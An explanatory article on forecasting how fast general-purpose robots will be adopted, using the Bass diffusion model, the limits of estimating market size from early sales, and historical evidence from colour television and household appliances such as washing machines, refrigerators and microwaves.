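# Forecasting how fast general-purpose robots will be adopted, from the history of appliances, computers, phones and industrial robots

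## How the spread of a new product is measured and modelled

A general-purpose robot is a machine meant to do many different physical tasks, whatever its shape. The best-known kind is the humanoid robot, which has a roughly human body on legs or a wheeled base. Industrial robots, the programmable jointed arms that factories have used for decades, fall outside the definition because they usually repeat one task. Forecasts of how many general-purpose robots people will eventually use range from hundreds of thousands to billions. Forecasters disagree partly about what the robots will be able to do and how much they will cost, and partly about how quickly a new durable product spreads once people can buy it. Researchers can study the second question using a long record of earlier products, from refrigerators to mobile phones, and a body of theory that sociologists and marketing researchers call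 the diffusion of innovations.

Diffusion theory is used to estimate when a household or firm buys its first general-purpose robot. News reports and company announcements mostly give other numbers, which can move in the opposite direction from first purchases.

### Shipments, sales and robots in use

Shipments are all the units that makers deliver in a period, whether or not anyone uses them. The installed base is the number of units in use at a given date. Penetration is the share of households or firms that own at least one unit. Replacement sales go to existing owners whose old unit has worn out.

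In a hypothetical country of one million households, every robot lasts exactly four years, every owner then buys another, and no household owns more than one at a time.

| Year | First-time buyers | Replacement sales | Total sales | Installed base at year's end | Penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 70,000 | 7% |
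| 4 | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 15% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 250,000 | 25% |
| 6 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 350,000 | 35% |
| 7 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 | 430,000 | 43% |
| 8 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 140,000 | 490,000 | 49% |

First-time purchases fell by 40% between year 6 and year 8, even though total sales reached a record in year 8. Sales alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the robot was reaching new households faster than ever. Cumulative sales also overstate the number of robots in use, because 150,000 of the 640,000 sold have been scrapped. If makers had also shipped 30,000 robots in year 8 that dealers had not sold, shipments that year would have reached 170,000, nearly three times the number of households buying for the first time.

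The gap is wider for firms, because a warehouse operator counts once towards penetration whether it has two robots on trial or five thousand at work. A model of first purchases can therefore show when firms start to try robots but leave out most of the units they buy later.

### The S-shaped curve

For most successful products, cumulative first purchases follow a stretched S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off as potential buyers run out. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, trace the standard account to the sociologist Everett Rogers, who in 1962 sorted buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. In Rogers's account, the earlier groups influence the later ones through conversation, example and social norms.

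An S-shaped adoption curve alone is weak evidence of its cause, because both copying and differences between buyers can produce one. If the price falls steadily and most households have middling incomes, sales will start slowly among the rich, surge when middle-income households can afford the product, and fade among the poor, even if nobody copies anyone else. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* uses a model of this sort, in which the propensity to buy varies across the population. The best-known copying model is a special case of it.

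### The Bass model

That best-known model comes from Frank Bass, then at Purdue University. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested it on eleven household durables and used it for a long-range forecast of colour television sales. It assumes that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. Write Y for the number who have bought so far and m for the market potential, the number who will ever buy. Then the rate of first purchases is

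dY/dt = p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y)

Both terms contain m − Y, the number of eventual buyers who have not yet bought. In the first term, a fixed fraction p of them, called the coefficient of innovation, buys each year without influence from earlier buyers, perhaps because of an advertisement or curiosity. In the second term, Y/m is the share of eventual buyers who already own the product, and q, the coefficient of imitation, sets how strongly they influence the rest. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the remaining buyers buy at a rate of 3% a year at launch. Once half of the eventual buyers own the product, the rate is 3% plus half of 38%, or 22% a year.

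If nobody owns the product at time zero, the equation has an exact solution for the share of eventual adopters who have bought by time t:

F(t) = Y/m = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

The peak follows from multiplying out the first equation, which gives pm + (q − p)Y − (q/m)Y². As Y grows this rises, reaches a maximum at Y = m(q − p)/2q, and falls. Putting that value into the solution gives the time to peak:

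t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

When q is smaller than p, first purchases are highest on the day of launch and decline from then on. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, illustrates this pattern with blockbuster films.

Suppose ten million households will eventually buy a robot, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. The ratio q/p is 12.7, its natural logarithm is 2.54, and dividing that by p + q, or 0.41, gives a peak in first-time purchases at 6.2 years. About 360,000 households buy a robot in the first year, and 3.3 million own one after five years. At the peak, 46% of eventual buyers have a robot, and new households are buying at a rate of 1.1 million a year. After ten years, 8.1 million households own one.

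Forecasters quote these two values more than any others. The usual credit goes to Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), whose *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. Other averages exist, however, and the choice matters a good deal. The marketing-research notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* list mean values of p from 0.0007 to 0.03 and of q from 0.38 to 0.53, so the popular pair joins the highest p on the list to the lowest q. For developed countries the notes give 0.001 and 0.51, which would put the peak at about 12 years. The average time to peak that they report is longer still: 16 years in developed countries and 19 in developing ones. (The mean of many products' peak times need not equal the peak time of a product with mean parameters, so 12 and 16 can both be right.)

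Most of the difference comes from p. Although p is much smaller than q, it determines how long imitators wait for someone to imitate. With q held at 0.38, cutting p from 0.03 to 0.003 moves the peak from 6.2 years to 12.6. A forecast of robot adoption that uses the average p and q in effect assumes a fast start.

### Takeoff, and other things the equation leaves out

Real products are often on sale for years before their sales follow anything like the Bass curve. That wait ends with what researchers call the takeoff, the first sharp, lasting jump in sales. *Innovation Diffusion*, by Muller and Peres, describes takeoff as the boundary between a product's introduction and the start of its organic growth. It cites work by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis on 31 successful product categories in the United States, from the car in 1898 to satellite broadcasting in 1990. The categories introduced after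 the Second World War took off on average six years after introduction, with penetration at 1.7% of market potential.

In the worked example, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the Bass curve passes 1.7% after about six months. Muller and Peres explain that the model is of little use for this early period because it assumes that social influence starts at once and that everybody is in touch with everybody else, when in reality both take time. Two products with very different waits before takeoff can therefore have similar values of p and q. A peak "after 6.2 years" is best read as 6.2 years from the start of organic growth, which for robots may not be the date of the first sale.

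The six-year average may understate the wait for a new product, because all 31 categories succeeded and products that never took off are left out. But the wait has also shortened over the decades, as Muller and Peres report from their work with Stefan Stremersch on 12 product categories. Falling prices bring takeoff forward, and entertainment products take off sooner than white goods such as refrigerators, which household robots resemble more closely.

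Sales grow rapidly after takeoff. In many cases a slowdown follows, in which sales fall and may or may not recover. The basic equation allows only one peak in sales, so it cannot represent a second rise.

Researchers have extended the Bass model in many ways, three of which matter for robots. For price, Bass and two co-authors multiplied the whole purchase rate by a factor that depends on percentage changes in price and advertising. When those changes are constant, the extended model reduces to the original, which helps explain why the original fits well without including price. For replacement, as Langrené and colleagues recount, later versions separate first-time from repeat sales, so one model can produce both the buyers column and the sales column of a table like the one above. For successive generations, John Norton and Bass gave each new version of a product its own curve, which includes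 both new buyers and customers who switch from the previous version.

### Why early sales do not reveal the size of the market

People most want a forecast to give them m, the size of the market, but early sales contain almost no information about it. In the expanded equation, pm + (q − p)Y − (q/m)Y², the last term is close to zero while Y is a tiny fraction of m. Since p is also small relative to q, early sales are roughly pm + qY. A forecaster can therefore estimate q from how fast sales compound, and the product pm from how many people buy unprompted, but can't separate p from m. A small market where a large share of people buy unprompted would have nearly the same early sales as an enormous market where a small share do.

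Two invented robot markets show how hard it is to tell a market's final size from early sales. Both have q = 0.4 and begin with 3,000 unprompted buyers a year, but the second will end up a hundred times larger. The first has an m of one million and a p of 0.003, and the second has an m of a hundred million and a p of 0.00003. After three years the first market has 17,200 owners and the second 17,400. After five years they have 46,200 and 47,900, a gap that ordinary errors in sales data would hide. The curves are clearly apart only by year ten, at 291,000 and 400,000 owners. Sales peak after about 12 years in the first market and 24 in the second.

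Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, turned this into a theorem. They treated each purchase as a random event and asked how precisely any unbiased method could estimate m from the purchases observed so far. The squared relative error after n purchases is at least of the order of m²/n³, so a useful estimate needs roughly m^(2/3) buyers. In a market of a hundred million, that is about 215,000 buyers, or a fifth of one per cent. Reaching even this small share takes a long time, because growth by imitation is close to exponential. The time to reach a given number of buyers therefore grows with the logarithm of that number, and the logarithm of m^(2/3) is two thirds of the logarithm of m. So where imitation drives adoption, m cannot be learned until at least two thirds of the time to the peak has passed. The proof assumes that q and pm are already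 known, which makes the problem easier than the one forecasters face in practice.

The two-thirds figure applies to products with a very low p. The theoretical wait is shorter when innovators make up a substantial part of demand, and it is almost zero for a large market with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. In practice the wait may be longer, because the theorem accounts only for the randomness of individual purchases. Annual sales also change with recessions, price cuts and unsold stock, and the Bass equation is itself an approximation.

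Baek and colleagues also tested the estimation on real data, including records of flu seasons, which follow closely related equations. Two thirds of the way to the peak, about half of their predictions of the peak were still wrong by more than 50%. When they supplied the true size of the affected population and estimated only the other parameters, almost 90% of predictions at the same point were within 50%. Nearly all the difficulty therefore comes from estimating the population size. For robots, the equivalent is the size of the eventual market, which is also where forecasts of hundreds of thousands of robots and forecasts of billions differ most.

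### Data that start late or stop early

Even p and q, which are easier to learn, come out wrong when the sales record is missing one of its ends.

Statistical offices and trade associations tend to begin counting a product when it is already selling, and an analyst may then treat the first recorded year as year zero. If a share F₀ of eventual buyers had bought before the count began, the Bass equation implies that the remaining sales exactly follow another Bass curve, with a coefficient of innovation of p + qF₀, a coefficient of imitation of q(1 − F₀) and a market potential of m(1 − F₀). The apparent p is too high and the apparent q too low, because the analyst mistakes people who copied unrecorded earlier buyers for people who copied nobody.

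The distortion can be large. If a product's true values are p = 0.003 and q = 0.407, but the record starts when 6.6% of eventual buyers already own it, the fitted values will be p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which are the textbook averages. The fitted peak will come 6.2 years after the record begins, whereas the true peak comes 12 years after launch, because the record omits nearly six years of slow early sales. This may partly explain why published averages of p differ so widely, and it is a reason to check when the records behind any such average began.

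Data that end before the market is full bias the estimates in a different way. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that the estimated ceiling, m, often lies close to the total reached in the last year of data, so the market appears nearly full whatever year the data end. Across twelve innovations, each 10% rise in observed penetration went with a rise of roughly 5% in estimated m, a fall of 10% in q and a rise of 15% in p. Their simulations produced drifts of about the same size even when the Bass model had generated the data, so a wrong model cannot be the whole explanation. Under realistic conditions, the method could underestimate m and p by 20% each and overestimate q by 30%. They attributed these errors to estimating too much from too few data points. When they made the model more flexible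 for six innovations by adding free parameters, the drift got worse.

On this evidence, a forecaster who fitted the model to the first few years of robot sales would tend to underestimate the size of the market and overestimate how fast it fills. Correcting the estimates by a fixed percentage would be unwise, because *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that they can drift in the opposite direction, depending on how lopsided the underlying sales curve is.

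Studying only owners creates a related problem. *Tricked by Truncation* examines data sets that leave out everyone who has not yet bought. Everyone in such a sample buys by the closing date, so the chance of buying, among those still waiting, must rise towards certainty as that date approaches. With standard methods, this rise looks like social contagion even when there is none. A survey of early robot owners would have this flaw.

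### Getting the market size from somewhere else

In principle, four annual sales figures are enough to fit p, q and m by regression. But Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating m from other data, such as a survey of people's long-term intentions to buy, and using the regression only for p and q. Before launch there are no sales to fit, so forecasters take p and q from an earlier product they judge to be similar, called an analogue.

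Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, do this more formally for battery electric cars in Germany. They start with a probability distribution over p, q and m, drawn from earlier technologies and expert judgement, and update it with each new sales figure. This usefully makes the uncertainty explicit, but the first forecasts can be no better than the earlier products and opinions they are based on.

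Choosing those products takes judgement, and some evidence can guide it. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that consumer durables that spent longer between development and market launch had a lower p and a later sales peak. Engineers were building humanoid prototypes decades before anyone offered a humanoid robot to households. If the same relation holds for household robots, a p of 0.03 is too high for them.

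Analogues also introduce a bias that careful matching cannot remove, because the products with well-documented sales curves are the ones that sold. Lilien and colleagues point out that a forecast using parameters from these products assumes success. They advise including the probability of failure in the model, and add that little is known about the sales patterns of innovations that failed.

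## Colour television and the first Bass forecast

The Bass model became well known for its forecast of colour television sales in the United States. RCA, the electronics company that promoted colour most heavily, began making colour sets in 1954. Output stayed tiny for eight years, then rose by two thirds or more every year until 1966. The industry had expected this surge years too early, and when it came, companies built far more factory capacity than they could use.

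### The slow years, 1954 to 1961

RCA started producing colour sets at Bloomington, Indiana, on 25 March 1954. The first run was about 5,000 sets at $1,000 each, and there was very little to watch in colour, according to the US Census Bureau's *50th Anniversary of ‘Wonderful World of Color’ TV* (2004). Even the cautious forecasts for that year were too high. Walter Baker, who chaired the industry's standards committee, expected about 75,000 sets, according to TIME's *The Color Gamble*, and other experts said 150,000.

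RCA was bolder about the following years, forecasting sales of 10.2 million sets over five years in its house magazine, Radio Age (1954). The table compares that forecast with production figures from the Early Television Museum (1997) and with estimates of the number of homes that had colour. The estimates come from NBC, RCA's own network, and the National Association of Broadcasters reprinted them in *Dimensions of Television* (1966). For 1965, the last year in the production series, the table uses a sales figure from TIME (1967) instead.

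| Year | RCA's 1954 forecast of sales | Sets made | Homes with colour at year's end | Growth in homes over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 70,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | |
| 1955 | 350,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 260% |
| 1956 | 1,780,000 | 90,000 | 85,000 | 372% |
| 1957 | 3,000,000 | 85,000 | 165,000 | 94% |
| 1958 | 5,000,000 | 80,000 | 250,000 | 52% |
| 1959 | | 90,000 | 340,000 | 36% |
| 1960 | | 120,000 | 445,000 | 31% |
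| 1961 | | 140,000 | 590,000 | 33% |
| 1962 | | 450,000 | 950,000 | 61% |
| 1963 | | 750,000 | 1,610,000 | 69% |
| 1964 | | 1,500,000 | 2,810,000 | 75% |
| 1965 | | 2,700,000 | 5,220,000 | 86% |

At the end of 1958, the number of homes with colour television was about a fortieth of the number of sets RCA had expected to sell by then. TIME's *Faded Rainbow* (1956) had called colour "the most resounding industrial flop of 1956". RCA's chairman, David Sarnoff, had predicted up to 1.5 million sets in operation by the middle of that year, but the magazine counted no more than 75,000. Manufacturers then said they would pass a million sets a year in 1958, but they made only 80,000 that year.

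RCA had counted on a steep fall in price. Television Digest (1954) printed the company's revenue and unit forecasts, which imply a price of about $430 a set in 1956, roughly half the $800 to $900 that RCA was quoting for its first models. By 1957 RCA had a model under $500, and the networks were showing more colour programmes, yet output fell slightly that year and again the next. TIME blamed the product. Most programmes were still in black and white and looked poor on a colour set, and tuning was so difficult that customers were discouraged as they watched the salesman struggle with it. RCA also had little help from other manufacturers. TWICE, a trade publication, describes RCA dragging the industry into colour on its own, spending millions on advertising, promotions and payoffs to distributors and shop staff.

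A Bass forecast made at this point would have been far too low. Fitting the equation by ordinary regression to the production figures for 1954 to 1958 gives a market potential of about 270,000 sets, slightly fewer than makers had already produced. Sales had stalled, and in the equation sales can stop growing only because too few potential buyers remain. This underestimate is an extreme case of the bias that Van den Bulte and Lilien measured.

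### The surge and the forecasts for 1967

In January 1962 an RCA executive told a dealers' convention that the last quarter of 1961 would be known as "the turning point in color television", as Broadcasting Telecasting (1962) reported. Earlier predictions of a breakthrough had failed, so dealers had good reason to doubt this one, but it was right. Output more than tripled in 1962. By late 1963 the constraint was supply. Television Digest described a shortage of picture tubes and cited RCA surveys that pointed to demand for more than 1.5 million of them in 1964. Makers built about 1.5 million sets that year. Forecasting one year ahead had become fairly easy because sales were under way and order books were full.

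*The Color Television Industry* (Ward, 1966), published in the *Financial Analysts Journal* in November 1966, projected sales of 6.5 to 7.0 million colour sets for 1967. Shortages of labour, materials and tubes had held 1966 output to between 4.5 and 4.7 million, below the 5.0 to 5.5 million expected earlier, so any shortfall looked like a supply problem. Ward expected sales to grow because consumers preferred colour, few homes yet had it, and demand tends to spread fast in the early stages. He also worried about falling prices, but mainly for their effect on profits.

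By mid-1967, 1.3 million unsold colour sets sat in warehouses and stockrooms. TIME reported that manufacturers had expected to sell over seven million during the year but had just cut their estimate by a million, because sales were running only 8% ahead of 1966. At that pace, sales for the full year would have been about 5.1 million sets. Even the reduced estimate of around six million was below the bottom of Ward's range.

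### Bass's eleven durables and his forecast

Frank Bass had expected the boom to end soon. The journal version of his paper was published in January 1969, after the year in which he said sales would peak, but the reference list of *Comments on “A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables”* dates the first version, a Purdue working paper, to 1966.

Bass first fitted his equation to the sales histories of eleven household durables. His estimates of p ranged from 0.0026 for refrigerators to 0.029 for steam irons, and of q from 0.17 for home freezers to 0.65 for record players. With his estimates, the formula for the time to peak gives 20 years for refrigerators and just under five for record players. The model matched the size and date of the sales peaks well, but fitting historical data is an easier test than predicting a future peak.

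According to INFORMS's *Who Is Frank M. Bass?* (1998), a profile that his university first published, Bass forecast in 1966 that colour television sales would level off in 1968 at about seven million sets or a little less. By then, companies had built capacity for 14 million. Bass remembered getting angry letters and phone calls, and said some people on Wall Street were "especially nasty". The profile reports that sales peaked in 1968 and that some manufacturers went out of business.

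This source is friendly to Bass and gives no sales figure for 1968. *Color Television Market Penetration Dynamics* (LaPadula, 1973) gives his forecast some support. LaPadula, who worked at Bell Laboratories, fitted a quite different model to colour television ownership from 1954 to 1971. On the fitted curve, the share of households with colour rose by 6.4 percentage points in 1966, 7.1 in both 1967 and 1968, 7.0 in 1969 and 6.5 in 1970. First purchases therefore seem to have levelled off when Bass said they would, though a smoothed curve can't settle the exact year.

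The Bass equation leaves out replacements and second sets, so it does not forecast total sales. Reynolds and Law (1980) recorded for the US International Trade Commission that American factories made 2.7 million colour sets in the second quarter of 1980 and nearly as many in the quarter before, a pace of more than ten million a year. Many of these must have been replacements or second sets, because most homes already had colour by then. A manufacturer who took seven million as the permanent limit of the business would have underestimated demand, the opposite of the mistake manufacturers made in 1966.

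### Why the Bass curve beat extrapolation

Bass's figure for 1968 is almost the same as the one Ward and the manufacturers gave for 1967, but they disagreed about what came next. Sales had risen by two million sets in 1966, from 2.7 to 4.7 million. Adding two million a year gives 6.7 million in 1967, in the middle of Ward's range, then 8.7 million in 1968 and 10.7 million in 1969. Repeating the percentage growth of 1966 gives 8.2 million in 1967 and 14.2 million in 1968, which is very close to the capacity the industry had built. Neither calculation limits the number of buyers.

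The Bass equation includes that limit, and anyone could have estimated it in 1966. About 54 million American homes had a television and 5 million had a colour one, which left 49 million with only black-and-white sets. Factories making 14 million colour sets a year would have supplied all of those homes in three and a half years.

Five years of rapid growth also helped somewhat. The regression that failed on the data to 1958 does far better on the figures for 1962 to 1966, putting the market at about 46 million sets and the peak in 1968 and 1969. But its estimate of peak sales is ten million a year, over 40% above Bass's forecast. It also gives a q of 0.92, higher than for any of his eleven durables, and a p slightly below zero, which makes no sense as a rate of buying. The data available in 1966 were therefore enough to date the peak fairly well, but estimating its height still required judgement.

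NBC had the same advantages when it forecast, in the mid-1960s, that 82% of homes would have colour television by 1977. The forecast was very good for one made a decade ahead. The actual share was 77.1%, and it reached 83% three years later, according to the Early Television Museum's *NBC Hatches Rainbow of Color*.

Forecasters of general-purpose robots are much closer to RCA's position in 1954 than to Bass's in 1966, because they have no run of household sales after takeoff from which to estimate q and no obvious figure for m. Colour television improved on a product that more than nine in ten homes already owned and used every day, so the number of existing sets gave a sensible ceiling for m. No machine now in people's homes gives a similar ceiling for a robot that might cook, clean and lift.

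### Price, income and programmes

The growth rates in the last column of the table fit poorly with the idea that buyers mostly copied one another. On any Bass curve, the percentage growth in owners falls every year, because unprompted buyers become a smaller share of the total and each owner has fewer people left to influence. Growth in colour homes fell until 1960, then rose for five years in a row. No single set of values for p, q and m can produce this pattern, so something outside the equation must have changed.

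LaPadula's model describes the adoption of colour television without imitation. Within each income group, the share of non-owners who buy in a year is the product of a constant, the fraction of network programmes in colour, and the willingness of households at that income to pay the price of the cheapest set. The estimated constant was 0.223, so if every programme were in colour and every household willing to pay, about 22% of the remaining households would buy each year. With only three fitted parameters, the model stayed within 30% of actual ownership while ownership grew more than a thousandfold. When LaPadula added peer influence and the prestige of owning a colour set, the fit improved too little to justify the extra parameters.

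The most famous success of a model based on copying can therefore be explained well without any copying. LaPadula also re-estimated the constants from data up to 1965, and ownership through 1971 stayed inside the model's error band. But that test used the actual prices, incomes and programme schedules of the later years, which nobody had in 1965. Price also can't be the whole explanation, because LaPadula links the revival of growth to price cuts that began around 1963 and 1964, and on NBC's figures the number of colour homes had already grown by 61% in 1962.

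It was clearly part of it. In the slump of 1967 Philco-Ford sold a colour set for $299, and its first-half sales rose by 65% while the industry's rose by 8%, though some of those buyers would presumably have bought a dearer brand. Income mattered as well. Households on $10,000 or more made up less than a quarter of the total and bought 43% of new colour sets, according to survey figures in Merchandising Week (1967). (The figures appeared in an advertisement for a magazine with affluent readers, but LaPadula's survey data also show ownership rising with income.)

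British evidence supports the same conclusion. Karshenas and Stoneman (1990), in *The Role of Exogenous and Endogenous Learning and Economic Factors*, argued that Bass-type models are biased towards imitation because they assume that owners never stop influencing others. In their model, each owner's influence fades as the people they know buy sets, and the chance of buying varies with disposable income, price and credit conditions. If the fading rate is zero and economic conditions are constant, the model reduces to Bass's. It fitted the spread of colour television in the United Kingdom better than the existing models did, and influences other than earlier owners dominated.

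Companies kept using the Bass model despite this. In the mid-1980s RCA used a modified version to forecast sales of music CDs from sales of CD players, and the University of Notre Dame's *The Bass Model In Action* describes the result as quite accurate. This was an easier problem than forecasting colour television in 1954, because every player sold added a known customer for discs. According to Gentry's *Forecasting Consumer Adoption of Technological Innovation* (2003), researchers by then agreed that no single diffusion model was best for every situation. The history of colour television supports this view, since one equation with one set of values could not cover even that single product from its launch to its peak.

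## Washing machines, refrigerators and other household appliances

A household robot would mostly take over housework, so washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators are closer precedents than colour television, which gave people something new to do in the evenings. Americans have been buying such appliances for more than a century, and some spread much faster than others.

### From a tenth of homes to half

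The launch years below come from Kohli and colleagues. The other dates are estimates, and most could be wrong by a few years.

| Appliance | Launched | In 10% of US homes | In 50% of US homes | Years from launch to 10% | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | 1908 | 1921 | 1947 | 13 | 26 |
| Washing machine | 1910 | 1922 | 1941 | 12 | 19 |
| Refrigerator | 1913 | 1931 | 1941 | 18 | 10 |
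| Dishwasher | 1912 | early 1960s | 1997 | about 50 | about 35 |
| Microwave oven | 1955 | 1979 | 1986 | 24 | 7 |

In 1920, 9% of American families had a vacuum cleaner, 8% a washing machine and 1% a mechanical refrigerator (Econlife, 2014, *technology and the gender gap*). Vacuum cleaner ownership was 73% in 1959 (Scott and Pavlisa, 2025, *Labor-saving durables, women’s labor-force participation, and government macroeconomic policy*). An S-curve through the two vacuum cleaner figures reaches 50% in 1947. By 1940, more than 60% of homes with electricity had a washing machine, and refrigerators overtook washing machines that year (Peter Scott, 2020, *“Forced Selling”, Domesticity, and the Diffusion of Washing-Machines in Inter-War America*). About four in five homes had electricity by then, so washing machines and refrigerators were each in roughly half of all homes. Microwave ovens went from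 8% of homes in 1978 to 83% in 1997.

Published figures for these products often disagree. MacSurfer's *The 100-Year March of Technology in 1 Graph* shows fewer than 10% of families owning a dishwasher in 1960, which is plausible, and fewer than 10% owning a washing machine in 1930, which seems too low. Scott cites a trade estimate that 5.7 million homes, nearly a fifth of American households, had electric washers in January 1929. Trade estimates may themselves be too high. Trade sources put washing machine ownership at 93% in 1959, yet a much later federal survey, reported in The Day's *Dishwashers often go unused, survey finds*, found one in only 82.6% of homes. Long charts of appliance adoption usually join several such series, so a sudden bend in a curve may come from a change of source. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017), for example,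 uses Census Bureau data on refrigerators, washers and microwaves from 1992 to 2011 and an economics paper for the years before.

Even allowing for these errors, the last two columns of the table show little relationship between how long an appliance took to reach a tenth of homes and how fast it spread afterward. The microwave took twice as long as the washing machine to reach a tenth of homes, then spread almost three times as fast. Someone forecasting in 1975 from the microwave's first twenty years would have expected very little further growth.

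### Wiring, price and floor space

In 1920, 8% of American homes had a washing machine, and only 35% of families had electric lighting. About 23% of homes with electricity therefore had a washer, assuming that every machine was electric, though some may not have been. Scott's figure for 1925 is 24% of homes with electricity. If the two figures are comparable, nearly all the growth in ownership between 1920 and 1925 came from electricity reaching more homes. Dishwashers and automatic washing machines also need running water, which only a quarter of American houses had in 1890. A robot that charges from an ordinary socket would not have to wait for homes to get wiring or plumbing.

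Price limited adoption most where governments raised it. In early 1951 the average electric refrigerator in Britain cost nine weeks' wages for a male manual worker, and the average washing machine five and a half, according to Scott and Pavlisa. Until April 1958 the government added a purchase tax of between 50% and 66% of the wholesale price, and credit rules often required buyers to put down half the price upfront. The government used these measures to hold back spending and protect the pound. In 1959 only 14.6% of households in England and Wales had a refrigerator, compared with 75% in Australia, where income per head was about the same. British families were willing to buy appliances in general, since 70.5% of them owned a vacuum cleaner, which was much cheaper. Refrigerator ownership in the United Kingdom reached 60% in 1969 and 96% in 1981, as sales taxes fell and women's pay rose.

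In America, though, washing machines spread more slowly than refrigerators, despite being cheaper to buy and run. In 1940 the average washing machine cost less than half as much as the average refrigerator. Washing machine prices had already fallen sharply. In September 1930 the Easy company cut one model from $99.50 to $79.50, and by January 1933 the cheapest machines cost $30 to $40. Yet makers sold only slightly more machines in 1933 (967,000) than in 1929 (956,000). The Depression explains part of this, since sales might have fallen a lot without the price cuts, but refrigerators spread quickly in the same decade.

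Lack of space was one obstacle to adopting household appliances. Early washing machines needed rinse tubs beside them, which could triple the floor area required. Among New England families with incomes of $3,000 to $3,500 in the mid-1930s, only 8% in the largest cities had a washer, compared with 64% in small cities, where homes were larger. In Britain, many small kitchens could not easily hold both a washer and a refrigerator. An adult-sized robot would be similarly hard to fit in a small flat.

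Washing machines also competed with good laundry services. American households spent about $700 million on commercial laundries in 1928, while sales of electric washers came to $108 million. In the South, white families of modest income could employ Black laundresses, because discrimination had left these women with few other jobs and very low pay. Maytag, the largest washer manufacturer, closed its Atlanta branch in 1930. Buying a machine on credit was also riskier than using a laundry. A family short of money could send out less washing for a month, but if it missed instalments on a machine, it could lose both the machine and the money already paid.

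Manufacturers overcame some of this resistance by selling door to door. Easy's sales manager said this produced 70% to 75% of sales. Maytag's rule of thumb was that six demonstrations led to three machines left on trial and one sale. Selling this way was costly, and Sears later claimed it could sell the equivalent of a $155 machine for $89.50, mostly by taking a smaller retail margin. A diffusion curve fitted to washer sales in the 1920s therefore reflects the work of thousands of salesmen as well as the influence of one owner on another.

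### Saving time and filling it

In *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (1994), the economic historians Sue Bowden and Avner Offer found that housework appliances had spread more slowly than entertainment appliances in Britain and the United States. They argue that electronic entertainment met a stronger need, improved faster and appealed to the whole family, whereas housework machines mostly benefited the woman who did the housework. They also found that these machines did not reduce the hours spent on housework until television gave people a more attractive use for the time.

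In *Growing, Growing, Gone*, a marketing study of 30 product categories, Golder and Tellis (2004) reached a similar result from sales data. Sales of time-saving products grew more slowly, and for longer, than those of other products, while sales of products that enhance leisure grew faster and for a shorter time.

The microwave, which saves time, spread almost as fast as colour television. It took about seven years to go from a tenth of American homes to half, while colour television took about six and the washing machine took 19. One important difference between the microwave and the washing machine is how much time they saved. A microwave heats a meal in minutes and nobody has to stand over it. Early washing machines weren't automatic, so somebody had to stay nearby and feed wet clothes through powered rollers between each stage of the wash. Scott concludes that these machines removed most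 of the drudgery but much less of the time, while a commercial laundry removed nearly all of both. Bendix, an aviation company, introduced the first automatic in 1937, and home washing displaced commercial laundries in the 1950s, once automatics became affordable.

The hours a household robot saves its owner therefore matter more than the hours it works. Suppose a $20,000 robot does ten hours of housework a week for someone who values a free hour at $15. If it works alone, it saves $7,800 worth of time a year and repays its price in under three years. If the owner has to stay close by for eight of the ten hours, it saves $1,560 a year and takes nearly thirteen years to repay its price. These estimates leave out repairs and depreciation, as did a washing-machine company's booklet in 1922. A robot vacuum cleaner already works mostly unattended, but it does only one chore. A general-purpose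 robot that often needed its owner's help would be more like the washing machine of 1925. It could still sell, because many people will pay to avoid unpleasant work even when they save little time. Half of American homes had bought a washer before automatic ones were common.

The value of a free hour also varies between households. In the British survey of 1953 that Scott and Pavlisa analysed, an extra pound earned by a wife raised the chance of owning a washing machine or refrigerator about twice as much as an extra pound earned by her husband. Between 1969 and 1981, households with a working wife were nearly five percentage points more likely to own each machine than otherwise similar households. This is a correlation, and owning an appliance may also have made it easier for a wife to take a job. Still, it suggests that chore robots would sell first to people who do the housework themselves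 and could use the time saved to earn more or rest.

Some households would use a robot to replace paid help, which saves money but may leave them with more housework. Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* describes how this happened in prosperous American homes early in the twentieth century. As servants became scarce, housewives used vacuum cleaners to do the work that maids had done with brooms, and the housewives' own hours of housework rose. A family that dismissed its cleaner and then had to manage a robot could also end up spending more time on housework.

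### What makes sales take off

Golder and Tellis were also the first to study takeoff statistically. In their 1997 paper *Will It Ever Fly?*, they dated each product's takeoff to the first year in which its sales growth crossed a threshold. The threshold was higher when existing sales were low, because a rise from 1,000 units to 3,000 may mean less than a smaller percentage rise from a million. This rule identified the right year in over 90% of categories. Sales rose by more than 400% on average in the takeoff year.

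The six-year wait and 1.7% penetration that Muller and Peres cite are averages for Golder and Tellis's 16 post-war categories. By takeoff, prices in these categories had fallen to an average of 63% of their launch level. Products introduced before the war took an average of 18 years to take off. Golder and Tellis also fitted a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product that has not yet taken off will do so in a given year. Takeoff was more likely when prices were lower and penetration was higher. The model's predictions of the takeoff date had an expected average error of 1.9 years when made at launch and 1.2 years when made one year ahead.

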